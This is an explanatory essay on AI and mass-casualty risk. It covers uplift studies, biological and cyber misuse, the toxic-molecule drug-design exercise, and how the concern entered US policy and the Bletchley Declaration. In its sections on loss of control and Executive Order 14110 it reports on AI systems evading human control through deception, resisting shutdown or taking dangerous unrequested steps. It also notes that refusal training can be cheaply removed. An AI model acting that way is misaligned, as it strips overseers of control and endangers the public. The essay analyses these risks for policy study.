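# Public concern about AI and mass-casualty harm, and its entry into policy

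## What counts as mass-casualty harm from AI

Mass-casualty harm means the death or serious injury of many people in one event or campaign, though statutes differ on how many. The basic claim about AI is that someone who could not kill many people alone could do so with the help of an AI system. People often add that an AI system could cause such deaths without anyone intending it to. The systems at issue are mostly large language models, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. These are programs trained on vast amounts of text that answer questions, write computer code and increasingly carry out tasks with other software.

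Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* quotes Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the company behind Claude, as writing that "renting a powerful AI gives intelligence to malicious (but otherwise average) people." He suspects that there are many such people, and that if killing millions became easy, one of them would eventually do it. The argument depends on how many people want to do this, what stops them now, and how many of those obstacles a model removes. People who disagree about "AI and mass death" are often talking about different parts of this argument, or about different kinds of attack.

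### Four routes

AI help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons gets most of the attention. The research focuses heavily on biology, partly because a disease can spread far beyond the people an attacker reaches. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), guided by more than 100 experts, notes that chemical risks have been tested less.

A cyberattack can kill people indirectly, by shutting down a hospital, a water plant or a power grid. Anyone who attributes deaths to an AI-assisted cyberattack therefore has to show both that the AI system made a difference to the attack and that the outage killed people. The *International AI Safety Report* finds strong evidence that criminals and state-backed groups use AI in their operations. It leaves open whether AI has made attacks worse overall, since a rise in recorded attacks may also come from better detection.

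Shootings and bombings don't fit easily with the other harms in this category. The *International AI Safety Report* has sections on cyberattacks and on biological and chemical risks, but none on shootings or bombings. Such attacks usually kill fewer people than a pandemic would, and a shooting requires no specialist scientific knowledge. So the technical knowledge a chatbot supplied matters less than how it responded to someone who described a plan, and what the company did if it noticed.

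The remaining route is an AI system that acts on its own. Loss of control is harm done by a system that acts against the intentions of those who run it, whereas misuse is harm done by a person who uses a system as a tool, whether for weapons, cyberattacks or shootings. The *International AI Safety Report* uses "loss of control" more narrowly, for scenarios in which people could regain control only at extreme cost or never. For that to happen, a system would have to be able to undermine control, tend to use its abilities that way, and be deployed where it could do so. Some experts think the outcome could be human extinction. Others think the scenario is implausible because they expect that systems will never have the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch them first.

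Misuse and loss of control can overlap. For example, a person could deliberately instruct a system to escape oversight. Homeland Security News Wire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* also describes a concern that AI agents (systems that plan and act with little supervision) could take dangerous steps nobody requested while pursuing a legitimate research goal. It states that no public evidence shows an agent starting a biological-weapons project by itself. The distinction still matters because the remedies differ. A filter that blocks a would-be poisoner's questions does little about a system that causes harm unasked, and making a system follow instructions reliably also makes it more useful to the poisoner.

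### Uplift

Uplift is how much better people do at a task with an AI system than with the other means they already have, such as the internet. For a task that people either complete or fail, it is a difference between two success rates:

$$\text{uplift} = p_{\text{internet and model}} - p_{\text{internet alone}}$$

In a hypothetical trial, 5 of 100 people succeed at a laboratory task using only the internet, and 7 of 100 similar people succeed using the internet and a model. The uplift is 2 percentage points. The model also made success 1.4 times as likely, which sounds like a larger effect, but this ratio leaves out the starting rate. An increase from 5 in a million to 7 in a million would give the same ratio.

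The 2-point gap could easily be due to chance. With groups of this size, the 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of true values that fit the data) runs from about 5 points below zero to 9 points above it. A trial would need about 2,200 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a real gap this small.

Even if the model answers every question correctly, the uplift may be zero. The people who succeed might have found the same answers with a search engine, and the people who fail might do so because their cell cultures keep dying, they ask the wrong question, or they don't recognise the right answer when they get it.

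The Virology Capabilities Test has 322 questions about why laboratory experiments go wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, leading experts averaged 22% on portions of the test, novices with help from models averaged 28%, and recent models with no human involved averaged 55% to 61%. This suggests that the novices did not get the full benefit of the models' abilities, though some of the gap may come from newer models in the last group. The gap explains why *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) asks developers to publish scores for the human alone, the AI alone, and the human with the AI side by side.

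The gap between answering questions and doing physical work looks wider still in two 2026 studies. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* tested 57 novices on biology questions and computer tasks, and *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists the result as a fourfold gain in accuracy with models. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues had 153 novices attempt laboratory tasks that together model the making of a virus. Of those with models, 5.2% completed the core sequence, against 6.6% of those with the internet only, a difference well within chance. So few people finished that the interval for the ratio of the two rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, which means models might have cut success to a quarter or more than doubled it.

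Whether a model's added risk looks tolerable also depends on what the model is compared with. Suppose 5 in 100 attempts succeed with the internet alone, and each new model raises that by another 2 points. Each release looks tolerable because it adds only 2 points over the previous model, but the third adds 6 points over the internet alone. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) accepts comparison with existing models as one useful measure but, for this reason, warns against making it the only one.

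The word "uplift" also has different meanings in different documents. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), the research organisation RAND counts any increase in human performance from access to AI, while Britain's AI Safety Institute has used the word to mean helping bad actors with harmful tasks. OpenAI rarely uses the term, and has used it to mean a change in the model's own performance from one version to the next.

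Companies nonetheless base rules on uplift, mainly for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a company or a law requires stronger safeguards. Safeguards are measures that stop a model from giving dangerous help or keep it from the wrong users, such as training it to refuse, filtering questions and answers, and checking who holds an account. Users can remove many of these from models whose files anyone can download. One company sets its threshold at "material uplift" that would let a non-expert "reliably produce and deploy a CBRN weapon". *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which quotes this wording, objects that the company never says how much uplift is material. The wording doesn't settle whether 7 in 100 instead of 5 would count, though "reliably" suggests a good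 deal more.

### The barriers after knowledge

People face a knowledge barrier when they don't know which steps to take, in what order, or why a step failed. AI models affect this barrier more directly than the others. Much of the information is already public, as sceptics emphasise. But Jasper Götting of SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, told Transformer that typing a question and getting a synthesis is starkly different from hunting for the pieces yourself and probably failing.

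A person who knows how to cause mass-casualty harm still needs materials, practical skill and money, and has to want to do it. Materials include equipment and regulated substances. Sellers of made-to-order DNA can check what customers order and who they are, which is called synthesis screening. Most of the argument is about practical skill. Biologists use the term "tacit knowledge" for know-how that people learn by doing and seldom write down. Olvera's *Tacit Knowledge* gives the example of pipetting, which means moving small amounts of liquid with a precise dropper. Students sometimes need more than 50 attempts before it works.

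Olvera, in *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard*, argues for reassurance by imagining a project with seven steps, each with a 50% chance of working. If all seven must succeed, the project has about a 0.8% chance of success ($0.5^7$). A model that made one step certain would only raise this to about 1.6%.

The calculation is right, but it is quite sensitive to its inputs. If a model raised the chance of success at *every* step from 50% to 70%, the overall chance would rise to about 8%, ten times the starting figure. People can also retry failed steps, and with three attempts at each step and a 50% chance per attempt, the overall chance is about 39% even without AI. Retries take time, materials and money, which is why Olvera makes an exception for actors with very substantial resources. The steps are also unlikely to be independent, since someone with good practical skills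 will do better at several of them. The seven-step calculation shows why help with planning alone may achieve little, but it can't be used to estimate the real odds.

Researchers disagree about how much protection inexperience gives. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak draw on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience at SecureBio to argue that the simplest path to biological misuse needs only foundational skills, and that biosecurity professionals risk relying on the barrier too much. A reanalysis of the 153-person trial lends some support to this view. In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans reviewed the participants' conversations with the models and found that the models frequently gave wrong advice. On that reading, the participants failed partly because they lacked knowledge that better models could supply, and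 the analysis found that 2026 models gave more accurate advice. More accurate advice has not yet been shown to improve laboratory work, and only another trial with human participants could show that it does.

Lack of intent may be the barrier that has mattered most. David Manheim, who founded the Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience, told Transformer that the first question to ask about terrorism is "why there is so little of it". Most people don't want to commit it, and those who do rarely have deep biological expertise. Uplift alone is therefore not enough to estimate the number of attacks, let alone deaths. In the invented example, the model adds two successes per hundred people who try. That same uplift produces 0.2 extra successes if ten people try in a decade, but 20 if the task looks easier and a thousand try.

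The importance of each barrier also depends on the type of attack. A cyberattack needs no laboratory and few physical materials, so help in the form of text and code is more useful there. Where guns are easy to buy, someone who intends to carry out a shooting faces few barriers.

### Kinds of evidence

Nobody can ethically run the experiment that would settle the matter, so the evidence is indirect. People often treat different kinds of this evidence as interchangeable.

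Expert judgement covers questions that nobody has measured. Bettelheim and Owens (2026) report in *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* that the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, polled over 100 national security specialists. About 70% thought that AI already makes it meaningfully more likely that someone will develop a bioweapon, or that it will within two to three years. This figure combines specialists who see the danger now with those who expect it soon. Experts can also be wrong collectively. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, notes that the result of the 153-person trial surprised most domain experts and the superforecasters (people with a record of accurate prediction), and that several people then lowered their estimates of the risk somewhat.

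Question tests measure what a model can answer. They are quick, and developers can repeat them for every new model. Their main use for safety was to show when a model knew less than experts and so was unlikely to turn a novice into one. METR points out that models now beat experts on most of the biology tests, so the tests can no longer provide that reassurance. But a high score does not show that a model can turn a novice into an expert.

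A controlled trial assigns people at random to work with or without a model, and it is the only one of these methods that isolates the model's effect. Each trial covers one set of people, tasks and models, and *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* advises against generalizing beyond them. Many trials are also very small. The comparison in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* includes two wet-lab studies (studies of physical laboratory work), one with 8 participants and the other with 10. For legal and ethical reasons, researchers tend to use harmless stand-ins for the dangerous task. Trials are also slow, and four new frontier models appeared while the 153-person trial was running.

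It is also unclear whether a trial understates or overstates the danger. METR suggests that trials may understate it because participants take time to learn what a model can do. In the 153-person trial, 40% of the participants who had models never uploaded a photograph of their work. On the other hand, Hong and colleagues gave both groups a fully equipped laboratory, which removed most of the material and financial barriers.

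Incidents are the most concrete evidence and probably the easiest to read too much into. A case can show what a person asked, what the model answered and what the person then did, but it rarely shows what would have happened without the model, and the person's purpose may stay unclear. Bettelheim and Owens report that when Anthropic disclosed five cases of possible help towards biological weapons, it conceded that intent is hard to determine. Collections of cases help show the range of harms. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) draws on the incident monitor of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and finds harms to rights, physical safety and economic assets. An absence of recorded biological attacks involving AI is only weak reassurance, because biological attacks were already very rare before chatbots existed.

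Surveys measure what the public believes, including how many people worry, which people, and whether the number is rising. The wording of the question affects all of these results. They are evidence about what governments are likely to do about AI, but hardly any evidence about whether a novice with a chatbot can make a virus.

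## From specialist warnings to government policy, 2018 to 2023

In February 2018, 26 researchers published *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018), a survey of how people might use AI to do harm. It drew on a workshop in Oxford the year before and considered only technology that existed or seemed plausible within five years. The researchers expected AI to make many attacks cheaper, so that more people could carry them out, more often, and against targets that had not been worth the trouble before. Amodei, who was then working at OpenAI and is listed last among the 26, later made an argument about biology that is a special case of this.

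The examples were very different from his later ones, though. For physical attacks, Brundage and colleagues wrote mostly about drones and robots. In one invented scenario, a cleaning robot carries a bomb into a ministry and kills the finance minister. They thought a single person might become able to launch "very large-scale attacks using robots", and they worried most about attacks by individuals and small groups with unusual aims, like today's mass shooters. Their example of AI giving an unskilled person a skilled person's abilities was a self-aiming rifle.

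None of the scenarios involves someone using AI to make a disease or a poison. Biology comes up mainly as a field AI researchers could learn from, since biologists had agreed to pause some genetic experiments in the 1970s and were still arguing about how much dangerous research to publish. Brundage and colleagues did mention weapons of mass destruction, in a chapter on the balance between attackers and defenders. They called an attack on a facility that holds such weapons the most massive kind of harm but also the least likely, because the organisations with the most to lose would be the first to defend themselves. This argument is reasonable for guarded sites, but it doesn't apply to someone making a weapon alone in a laboratory, who doesn't need to attack a site.

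The AI systems that impressed people in 2018 recognised images and played games, and none could hold a useful conversation about virology. The survey is therefore not evidence that its 26 experts considered AI-assisted bioweapons and dismissed them. The survey also left out unintended harm, so loss of control appears only briefly, in the conclusion.

### A drug-design program with its aim reversed

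The demonstration that first caught officials' attention came from chemistry. Spiez Laboratory, the Swiss government's institute for protection against nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, holds a conference every two years on how new science might affect the treaties against chemical and biological weapons. For the 2021 meeting, it asked Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, an American drug-discovery company, to speak about how people could misuse software like its own. The company's program proposes new molecules that might work as medicines and normally avoids toxic ones. To prepare the talk, the team made it seek toxic molecules instead. In *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery*, Ekins, who runs the company, reproduces the team's account, in which they admit that the thought of misuse "had never previously struck us".

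In less than six hours the program proposed 40,000 molecules that met the team's threshold. Some were known chemical weapons, and the program predicted that many of the new molecules would be more toxic than the known weapons. Fabio Urbina, Filippa Lentzos, Cédric Invernizzi and Ekins published the result in the journal *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2022. Urbina told Scientific American, in *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*, that the work "felt a little surreal" because it was no different from what the company did every day.

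The 40,000 molecules are predictions, and the team didn't make or test any of them. Some may be harmless or impossible to make, and the exercise can't show how many. The software also generated known chemical weapons, which suggests that its predictions had some value. But anyone who wants a chemical weapon can already choose from known ones, and a longer list of candidates doesn't solve the harder problems of getting the materials, making the substance and surviving the attempt. The team were also specialists using software they had built, so the exercise didn't measure how much such software would help novices.

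News of the exercise nonetheless spread quickly. Ekins lists a contact with White House science and security staff in March 2022, and a talk in June to the Australia Group, a set of countries that coordinate export controls on materials for chemical and biological weapons. He also lists an invitation to a workshop involving the international body that oversees the ban on chemical weapons and, later, contact with a Pentagon agency, a telephone call from the FBI and a trip to Brazil sponsored by the US State Department. Ekins's own list shows who wanted to hear about the exercise, but not whether any of them changed a policy because of it.

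Publishing the result also risked advertising the danger it warned about. Spiez Laboratory reviewed the article before the authors submitted it, and the journal's editor and reviewers cut details beyond those the authors had already withheld. Ekins still asks whether the work should have been done at all. In early 2023 the same four authors recommended, among other things, that developers use waiting lists and controlled online access to limit who can use such tools. Both measures work only while the developer keeps the software on its own machines.

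### From ChatGPT to the extinction statement

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, near the end of the five years that Brundage and colleagues had tried to cover, and it quickly reached a mass audience. The drug-design program had been a specialist tool, of interest only to people who knew enough chemistry to use it. Because anyone could type a question into ChatGPT, the worry about misuse now extended beyond specialists to the general public.

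The warnings that followed were mostly about AI in general. In March 2023 Elon Musk and many others signed a letter asking for a pause in AI development. Two months later, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Big names in AI warn of risk of extinction from technology* (2023), hundreds of business leaders and academics signed a one-sentence statement. It said that mitigating "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

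The statement's signatures mattered more than its content. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) listed Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, both winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, as well as Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, counted more than 350 signatories. The people building the systems were now making the claim, so it was hard to dismiss as ignorance of the technology, although critics immediately questioned their motives.

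The statement doesn't specify how AI would cause extinction. It mentions pandemics as a comparison, which a reader could easily mistake for a prediction. The vague wording helped attract signatories, because people who feared engineered viruses and people who feared a system escaping control could sign the same sentence. It also made the statement less useful to legislators, who have to regulate something specific.

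### Amodei's two-to-three-year warning

Amodei gave a more specific warning on 25 July, when he testified before a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee alongside Bengio and Stuart Russell, another prominent AI researcher. Amodei (2023), in *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, grouped the risks by when he expected them. He described bias, privacy and misinformation as present problems, placed large-scale destruction through the misuse of science, "particularly in the domain of biology", two to three years away, and put threats to humanity as a whole further off.

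He based this on six months of work by Anthropic and outside biosecurity experts. He testified that some steps towards a biological weapon require knowledge that people can't find on Google or in textbooks, an answer to the objection that chatbots only repeat public information. The models of 2023 could fill in some of those steps, "but incompletely and unreliably". If progress continued, he saw a substantial risk that models would fill in all of them within two to three years, unless companies and governments put safeguards in place. More people would then have the technical ability to carry out a large-scale attack.

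Amodei's forecast extrapolated from three trends. Developers were using two to five times as many chips each year to train a model, chip speed was doubling every one to two years, and the efficiency of training methods was doubling every year. Together, these imply growth of about 6 to 20 times a year, or about 30 to 8,000 times over two to three years. This range is enormous and, more importantly, covers only what goes into a model. Predicting when models could supply "all the missing pieces" also requires knowing how fast the gaps in biological knowledge close as the inputs grow, and Amodei gave no figures for that. He described the findings only in coarse terms and offered senators private briefings, which was probably responsible but meant that outsiders couldn't check the claim.

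The hearing went well for Amodei. Reuters, in *US senators express bipartisan alarm about AI, focusing on biological attack* (2023), described concern in both parties, though the official record, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2023), lists only five senators as present at the start. Amodei was not the first to raise the subject in the Senate. Jason Matheny, who ran RAND, had testified about similar concerns in March. A classroom exercise at MIT had also tested chatbots on the subject that spring.

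The period Amodei named ended between July 2025 and July 2026. Part of his forecast held up well. METR pointed out that by 2026 models were beating experts on most biology question tests, so he was right about the direction of progress in written knowledge and roughly right about its speed.

The claim that more people would be *able* to carry out an attack has much weaker support. The 153-person laboratory trial used models from mid-2025, almost exactly two years after the hearing, and found no clear benefit for novices, perhaps partly because the models often gave wrong advice. For the tasks in that trial, then, models had still not filled in the missing pieces. When the three years were up, it was still unknown whether newer models would help novices more in the laboratory.

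The absence of such an attack doesn't settle whether Amodei was right, because he predicted an ability and made even that conditional on missing safeguards, which companies including his own then built. He also put no number on "substantial risk." In the spoken version that the Center for AI Policy quotes in *Takeaways From July 25 Senate Judiciary Hearing*, the sentence about two to three years omits the condition about safeguards, so a listener would have heard a plainer and more alarming forecast than a reader of the written version.

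He asked Congress to require testing of new models before release, with priority given to biological, cyber and radiological misuse, and accepted that this might slow the industry down considerably. That autumn Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, held a series of forums on AI where senators met executives, researchers and critics. The forums were closed, so it is harder to tell which arguments persuaded anyone there than at the July hearing. The White House imposed the first binding federal duty.

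### Executive Order 14110

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, and the Federal Register published it as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). The order covers subjects ranging from immigration to consumer protection. Its provisions on mass-casualty harm depend on a new legal category, the "dual-use foundation model".

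A model belonged in the category if it met several conditions together. Its developer had to have trained it on broad data, generally by letting it learn from raw material without human labels. It had to have at least tens of billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, and to be useful in a wide range of settings. Finally, it had to perform very well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or be easy to modify so that it did. The order gives three examples of such tasks:

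- "substantially lowering the barrier of entry for non-experts" to design, make, acquire or use CBRN weapons
- finding and exploiting software flaws automatically, against many possible targets
- evading human control through deception

These examples cover three of the four routes to mass-casualty harm, omitting shootings and bombings. The CBRN example comes close to defining uplift, although the order sets no number for "substantially" and doesn't specify what the non-expert would otherwise have used.

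Models counted even if they came with safeguards. Paul Scharre, who also co-wrote the 2018 paper, explained why in notes for the think tank CNAS (2023). Training a model can cost tens of millions of dollars, but modifying it afterwards may cost only a few hundred and can remove its training to refuse dangerous requests. So the drafters considered what a model could do without its safeguards. This test suits models that anyone can download, but it is rather strict for models that stay on a company's servers, since an outsider would first have to steal the model or get the company's permission to modify it.

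Biden gave the Commerce Secretary 90 days to require reports from any company that was developing such a model or showed an intention to. He relied on the Defense Production Act, which lets presidents direct industry for national defence. Companies had to report their training plans, who held the finished model, how they protected it from theft, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model behave badly. Until the government had written its own testing guidance, these results had to include any tests of whether the model made it easier for non-state actors to develop, acquire or use biological weapons. These interim requirements also covered software vulnerabilities and self-replication, but did not mention chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons.

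Nobody had a good way to measure whether a model lowered barriers "substantially", so the reporting requirement was initially based on the amount of computation used in training. Until the Commerce Department set its own conditions, it applied to any model trained with more than $10^{26}$ arithmetical operations. The order also required owners to report computing clusters that could perform $10^{20}$ operations per second. A cluster of that size, running at full theoretical speed, would take about 12 days to perform $10^{26}$ operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was a thousand times lower, at $10^{23}$ operations, which the same cluster could perform in about 17 minutes.

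That lower figure is perhaps the clearest sign of how much concern about biological risks influenced the order. It also fits awkwardly with the definition, because a model trained mostly on DNA has hardly been trained on "broad data". Computing power doesn't show whether a model is dangerous, but it has the advantage that a company can calculate it before training starts.

Companies had to report information to the government, but they didn't need permission to train or release a model. The interim wording covered tests "that the company has conducted", so a company that ran no biological tests had no biological results to report. Amodei had asked for a stricter rule, with compulsory tests that a model must pass.

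The order also included a section on CBRN threats, "with a particular focus on biological weapons". Biden told the Department of Homeland Security to assess how people might misuse AI for such weapons, and told the Pentagon to commission a study of AI and biosecurity from the National Academies, which advise the US government on science. The White House science office was to write a framework for screening orders of synthetic DNA and RNA, and agencies that fund life-science research were to require their grant holders to buy from sellers who followed it. Screening may have been the most practical measure in the section, because it can catch a dangerous order whether the customer learned what to buy from a chatbot or a textbook, and so would be useful even if fears about AI turned out to be exaggerated. However, the requirement applied only to buyers with federal funding, so it was unlikely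 to cover a terrorist.

Donald Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office and less than 15 months after it was issued. Some of the work done under it remained, since agencies had already issued rules and guidance, so a further order (Federal Register, 2025) required officials to review everything agencies had done under the old one. Congress had never put the reporting duty into a statute, so the president could remove its legal basis on his own.

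The Congressional Research Service, in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, notes that some tasks in a June 2026 order resemble those of 2023. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) sets up a voluntary framework through which developers can give the government access to their most capable models.

### The Bletchley Declaration

Two days after Biden signed his order, governments met at Bletchley Park in England for the first AI Safety Summit. The UK government published their agreement as *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). It lists 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union. They agreed that the most capable models had the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". They were "especially concerned" about cybersecurity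 and biotechnology.

The Declaration's wording is much softer than Biden's. It mentions neither weapons nor deaths, and its term "biotechnology" refers to an industry that most of these countries want to expand. It also doesn't oblige anyone to do anything specific. The countries resolved to support a network of scientific research on AI safety and to develop policies based on risk, while accepting that their approaches might differ. They also wrote at length about fairness, privacy and economic development. All this was probably necessary to get so many governments to agree.

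Even so, rival governments accepted the Declaration, which covered both misuse and loss of control, only five months after the extinction statement. Their agreement is good evidence that the concern had become respectable in diplomacy, but it does little to show that the concern was correct, because the countries themselves said more research was needed partly because these models were not well understood.

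### Why biology became the standard example

In 2018, specialists' main example of mass killing with AI was a swarm of drones, and in 2022 the best-known demonstration involved chemical weapons. By the end of 2023, officials cited biological risks first. Both the order and the Declaration also listed cyber risk, but biology was clearly the main concern about mass death.

Part of the reason is that a disease can spread, and legislators in 2023 already knew what a pandemic was. Chatbots also provide expert knowledge, which is an obvious problem if a lack of it is what keeps ordinary malicious people from making a biological weapon. By contrast, the scarcest ingredient in a nuclear weapon is material that states guard closely, a shooting needs no expertise, and a cyberattack kills only indirectly.

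Loss of control could in principle be worse than any of these, and the extinction statement was largely about dangers of that size. But Amodei told the senators that such risks are too abstract and distant for policy to address easily, and suggested dealing with nearer risks first, as practice. Biological misuse was one of these nearer risks, and Bloomberg News, in *Anthropic’s Amodei Warns US Senators of AI-Powered Weapons* (2023), quotes him on its "alarming combination of imminence and severity". Governments also already had biodefence offices and an incomplete system of DNA screening, whereas no agency had experience of an AI system that resists being switched off.

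These reasons explain why the example persuaded people, but they don't show that AI had made a biological attack more likely. An example can persuade because it is vivid and easy to act on. When Biden signed the order, the most specific evidence senators had heard came from unpublished work by a company that sells AI models, and nobody had published a controlled trial of uplift.

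## The dispute over who raised the alarm and why

In the autumn of 2023, outsiders could check very little of the evidence on AI-assisted weapons, and much of the argument was therefore about the people giving the warnings. Critics said that a wealthy donor had brought the subject to Congress, that AI companies profited from the fear, and that talk of catastrophe distracted from harm AI was already doing.

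All of this could be true even if chatbots really do help people make viruses, and sincere, unpaid people can also be wrong. Motives matter most when listeners have to take a claim on trust, as the senators did with Amodei's.

### Fellows in Congress

The donor was Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that gets most of its money from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It has close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time. Many effective altruists count preventing AI disasters among their top priorities.

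In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen fellows who worked on AI in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023) summarises the findings. Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, the three main allies of Schumer, who was leading the Senate's work on AI, each had one of these fellows. Another fellow had come straight from OpenAI to work for Richard Blumenthal, who had recently proposed licences for AI developers.

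This was legal under a 1970 law that lets non-profits pay for staff in Congress and federal agencies. It was also small compared with ordinary lobbying. Lazzaro notes that five big technology companies spent nearly $69 million lobbying the federal government in 2022. But fellows, unlike lobbyists, work inside congressional and agency offices.

The Horizon Institute for Public Service runs the best-known of these fellowships. According to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*, it started with $2.9 million from Open Philanthropy and has placed nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones. Horizon answered that it takes no policy positions, doesn't screen applicants for their views, and leaves the fellows' work entirely to their host offices. Some fellows have published essays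 against the apocalyptic view of AI.

Politico had documented who funded the fellows and where they worked, but the claim that they then steered senators towards catastrophic risks was an inference. Lazzaro's summary doesn't mention any bill or hearing that a fellow changed, and later reporting hasn't confirmed the claim. The Washington Examiner found that Senator Jim Banks hosted a Horizon fellow and then introduced a bill on chip exports, but his office didn't say whether the fellow had helped with it.

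Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, argues that fellows shouldn't work at all on policies in which their funder has an interest. This seems reasonable as a rule about conflicts of interest, and it doesn't depend on proof of influence or on any fellow having given bad advice.

### RAND and the executive order

Politico's second report, in December 2023, had stronger evidence of influence. It said that RAND staff had given the White House "substantial" written drafts for Executive Order 14110, particularly for the section containing the reporting duty and the CBRN weapons provisions. According to the Washington Examiner, RAND's president, Jason Matheny, had told an internal meeting in October that RAND's analyses "informed" a "key executive action" due the following week.

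The Senate Commerce Committee (2024) later published a letter to Matheny from Ted Cruz, its senior Republican. Cruz wrote that the order contained all six recommendations that a RAND official had made to the Senate in September 2023. This overlap is weaker evidence of RAND's influence than it seems, because the official testified only six weeks before Biden signed the order, when drafting was presumably well under way. He may have been repeating advice the White House had already accepted, or describing ideas that both had taken from elsewhere. Cruz also accused the administration of using the order to control speech. The reporting duty doesn't support that accusation, since it didn't tell companies what a model could say.

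RAND played down its role. A spokesman said it had supplied initial recommendations for some provisions. In DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden’s Executive Order* (2023), he described its work as researching important topics and sharing the results with policymakers. "Initial recommendations" and "substantial" drafts could describe the same documents.

Nobody disputes the funding. Open Philanthropy announced a $5.5 million gift for Matheny to spend at his discretion and listed it under its work on "potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence". Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* records another $10.5 million in October 2023, the month Biden signed the order.

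Matheny already held this view before the first of these gifts, having raised similar concerns with the Senate a month earlier, in March 2023. But he had previously founded the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Georgetown University think tank that Open Philanthropy funded almost entirely. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) puts that funding at $97 million between 2019 and 2021. It also cautions that donors often choose people who already agree with them, which still gives the donors' preferences more weight in policy.

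According to the same article, while Matheny was at the White House, he brought in Ben Buchanan from the Georgetown centre to work on AI policy. Buchanan replied that he had followed all the ethics rules and "answered only to President Biden and the senior White House staff". Georgetown kept paying his salary, but the federal government reimbursed the university each month, so the donor wasn't paying for his White House work.

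Some critics also suspect a financial motive, because Moskovitz invested in Anthropic's first big funding round in 2021. In 2025 he moved his stake, by then reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict. He clearly had a financial interest, but none of this reporting shows that it guided the grants.

Donors helped supply the staff and some of the text for American policy in 2023, and perhaps much of the urgency. They can't have been the only source of the concern. White House staff learned of the drug-design exercise in 2022 through a Swiss government laboratory and a journal article, and a network in Washington doesn't explain why China signed the Bletchley Declaration. Grant records also don't show whether a model can help a novice, which has to be tested in trials.

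### What companies gain

Regulatory capture happens when an industry gets regulators to serve its interests instead of the public's. Safety rules can favor large companies by imposing fixed costs. If a compulsory test cost $5 million, a company with $5 billion in revenue would spend 0.1% of it on the test, while a start-up with $10 million in revenue would spend half. Rules can also exclude a rival's way of doing business. Developers of open models let anyone download the files, so they couldn't comply with a rule that required them to control how people use their models.

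In October 2023, Andrew Ng, who co-founded the research group Google Brain and once taught Sam Altman, accused some large companies of spreading fear of extinction because they "would rather not have to try to compete with open source" (TechNewsWorld, *AI Expert Claims Big Tech Using Fear of AI*).

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, went further the same week, writing in a post quoted by Futurism that Altman, Hassabis and Amodei were "attempting to perform a regulatory capture of the AI industry". According to The Decoder, he thought that academics such as Hinton, Bengio and Russell were giving the lobbyists ammunition, and that the real disaster would be a few corporations controlling AI. In a CNBC interview carried by NBC Chicago, Hassabis denied that DeepMind was seeking regulatory capture.

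In October 2025, David Sacks, a venture capitalist and the White House's AI adviser, renewed the charge, accusing Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He blamed the company for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he said was hurting start-ups. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder whose post had provoked Sacks, called the attack "perplexing" and said the company agreed with the administration in many areas (The Decoder, *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*).

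Amodei published a rebuttal a week later, claiming common ground with Vice President JD Vance, and the investor Reid Hoffman also defended Anthropic (Nolan, 2025, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*). Amodei argued that start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers and that the California law the company had just supported exempted smaller companies.

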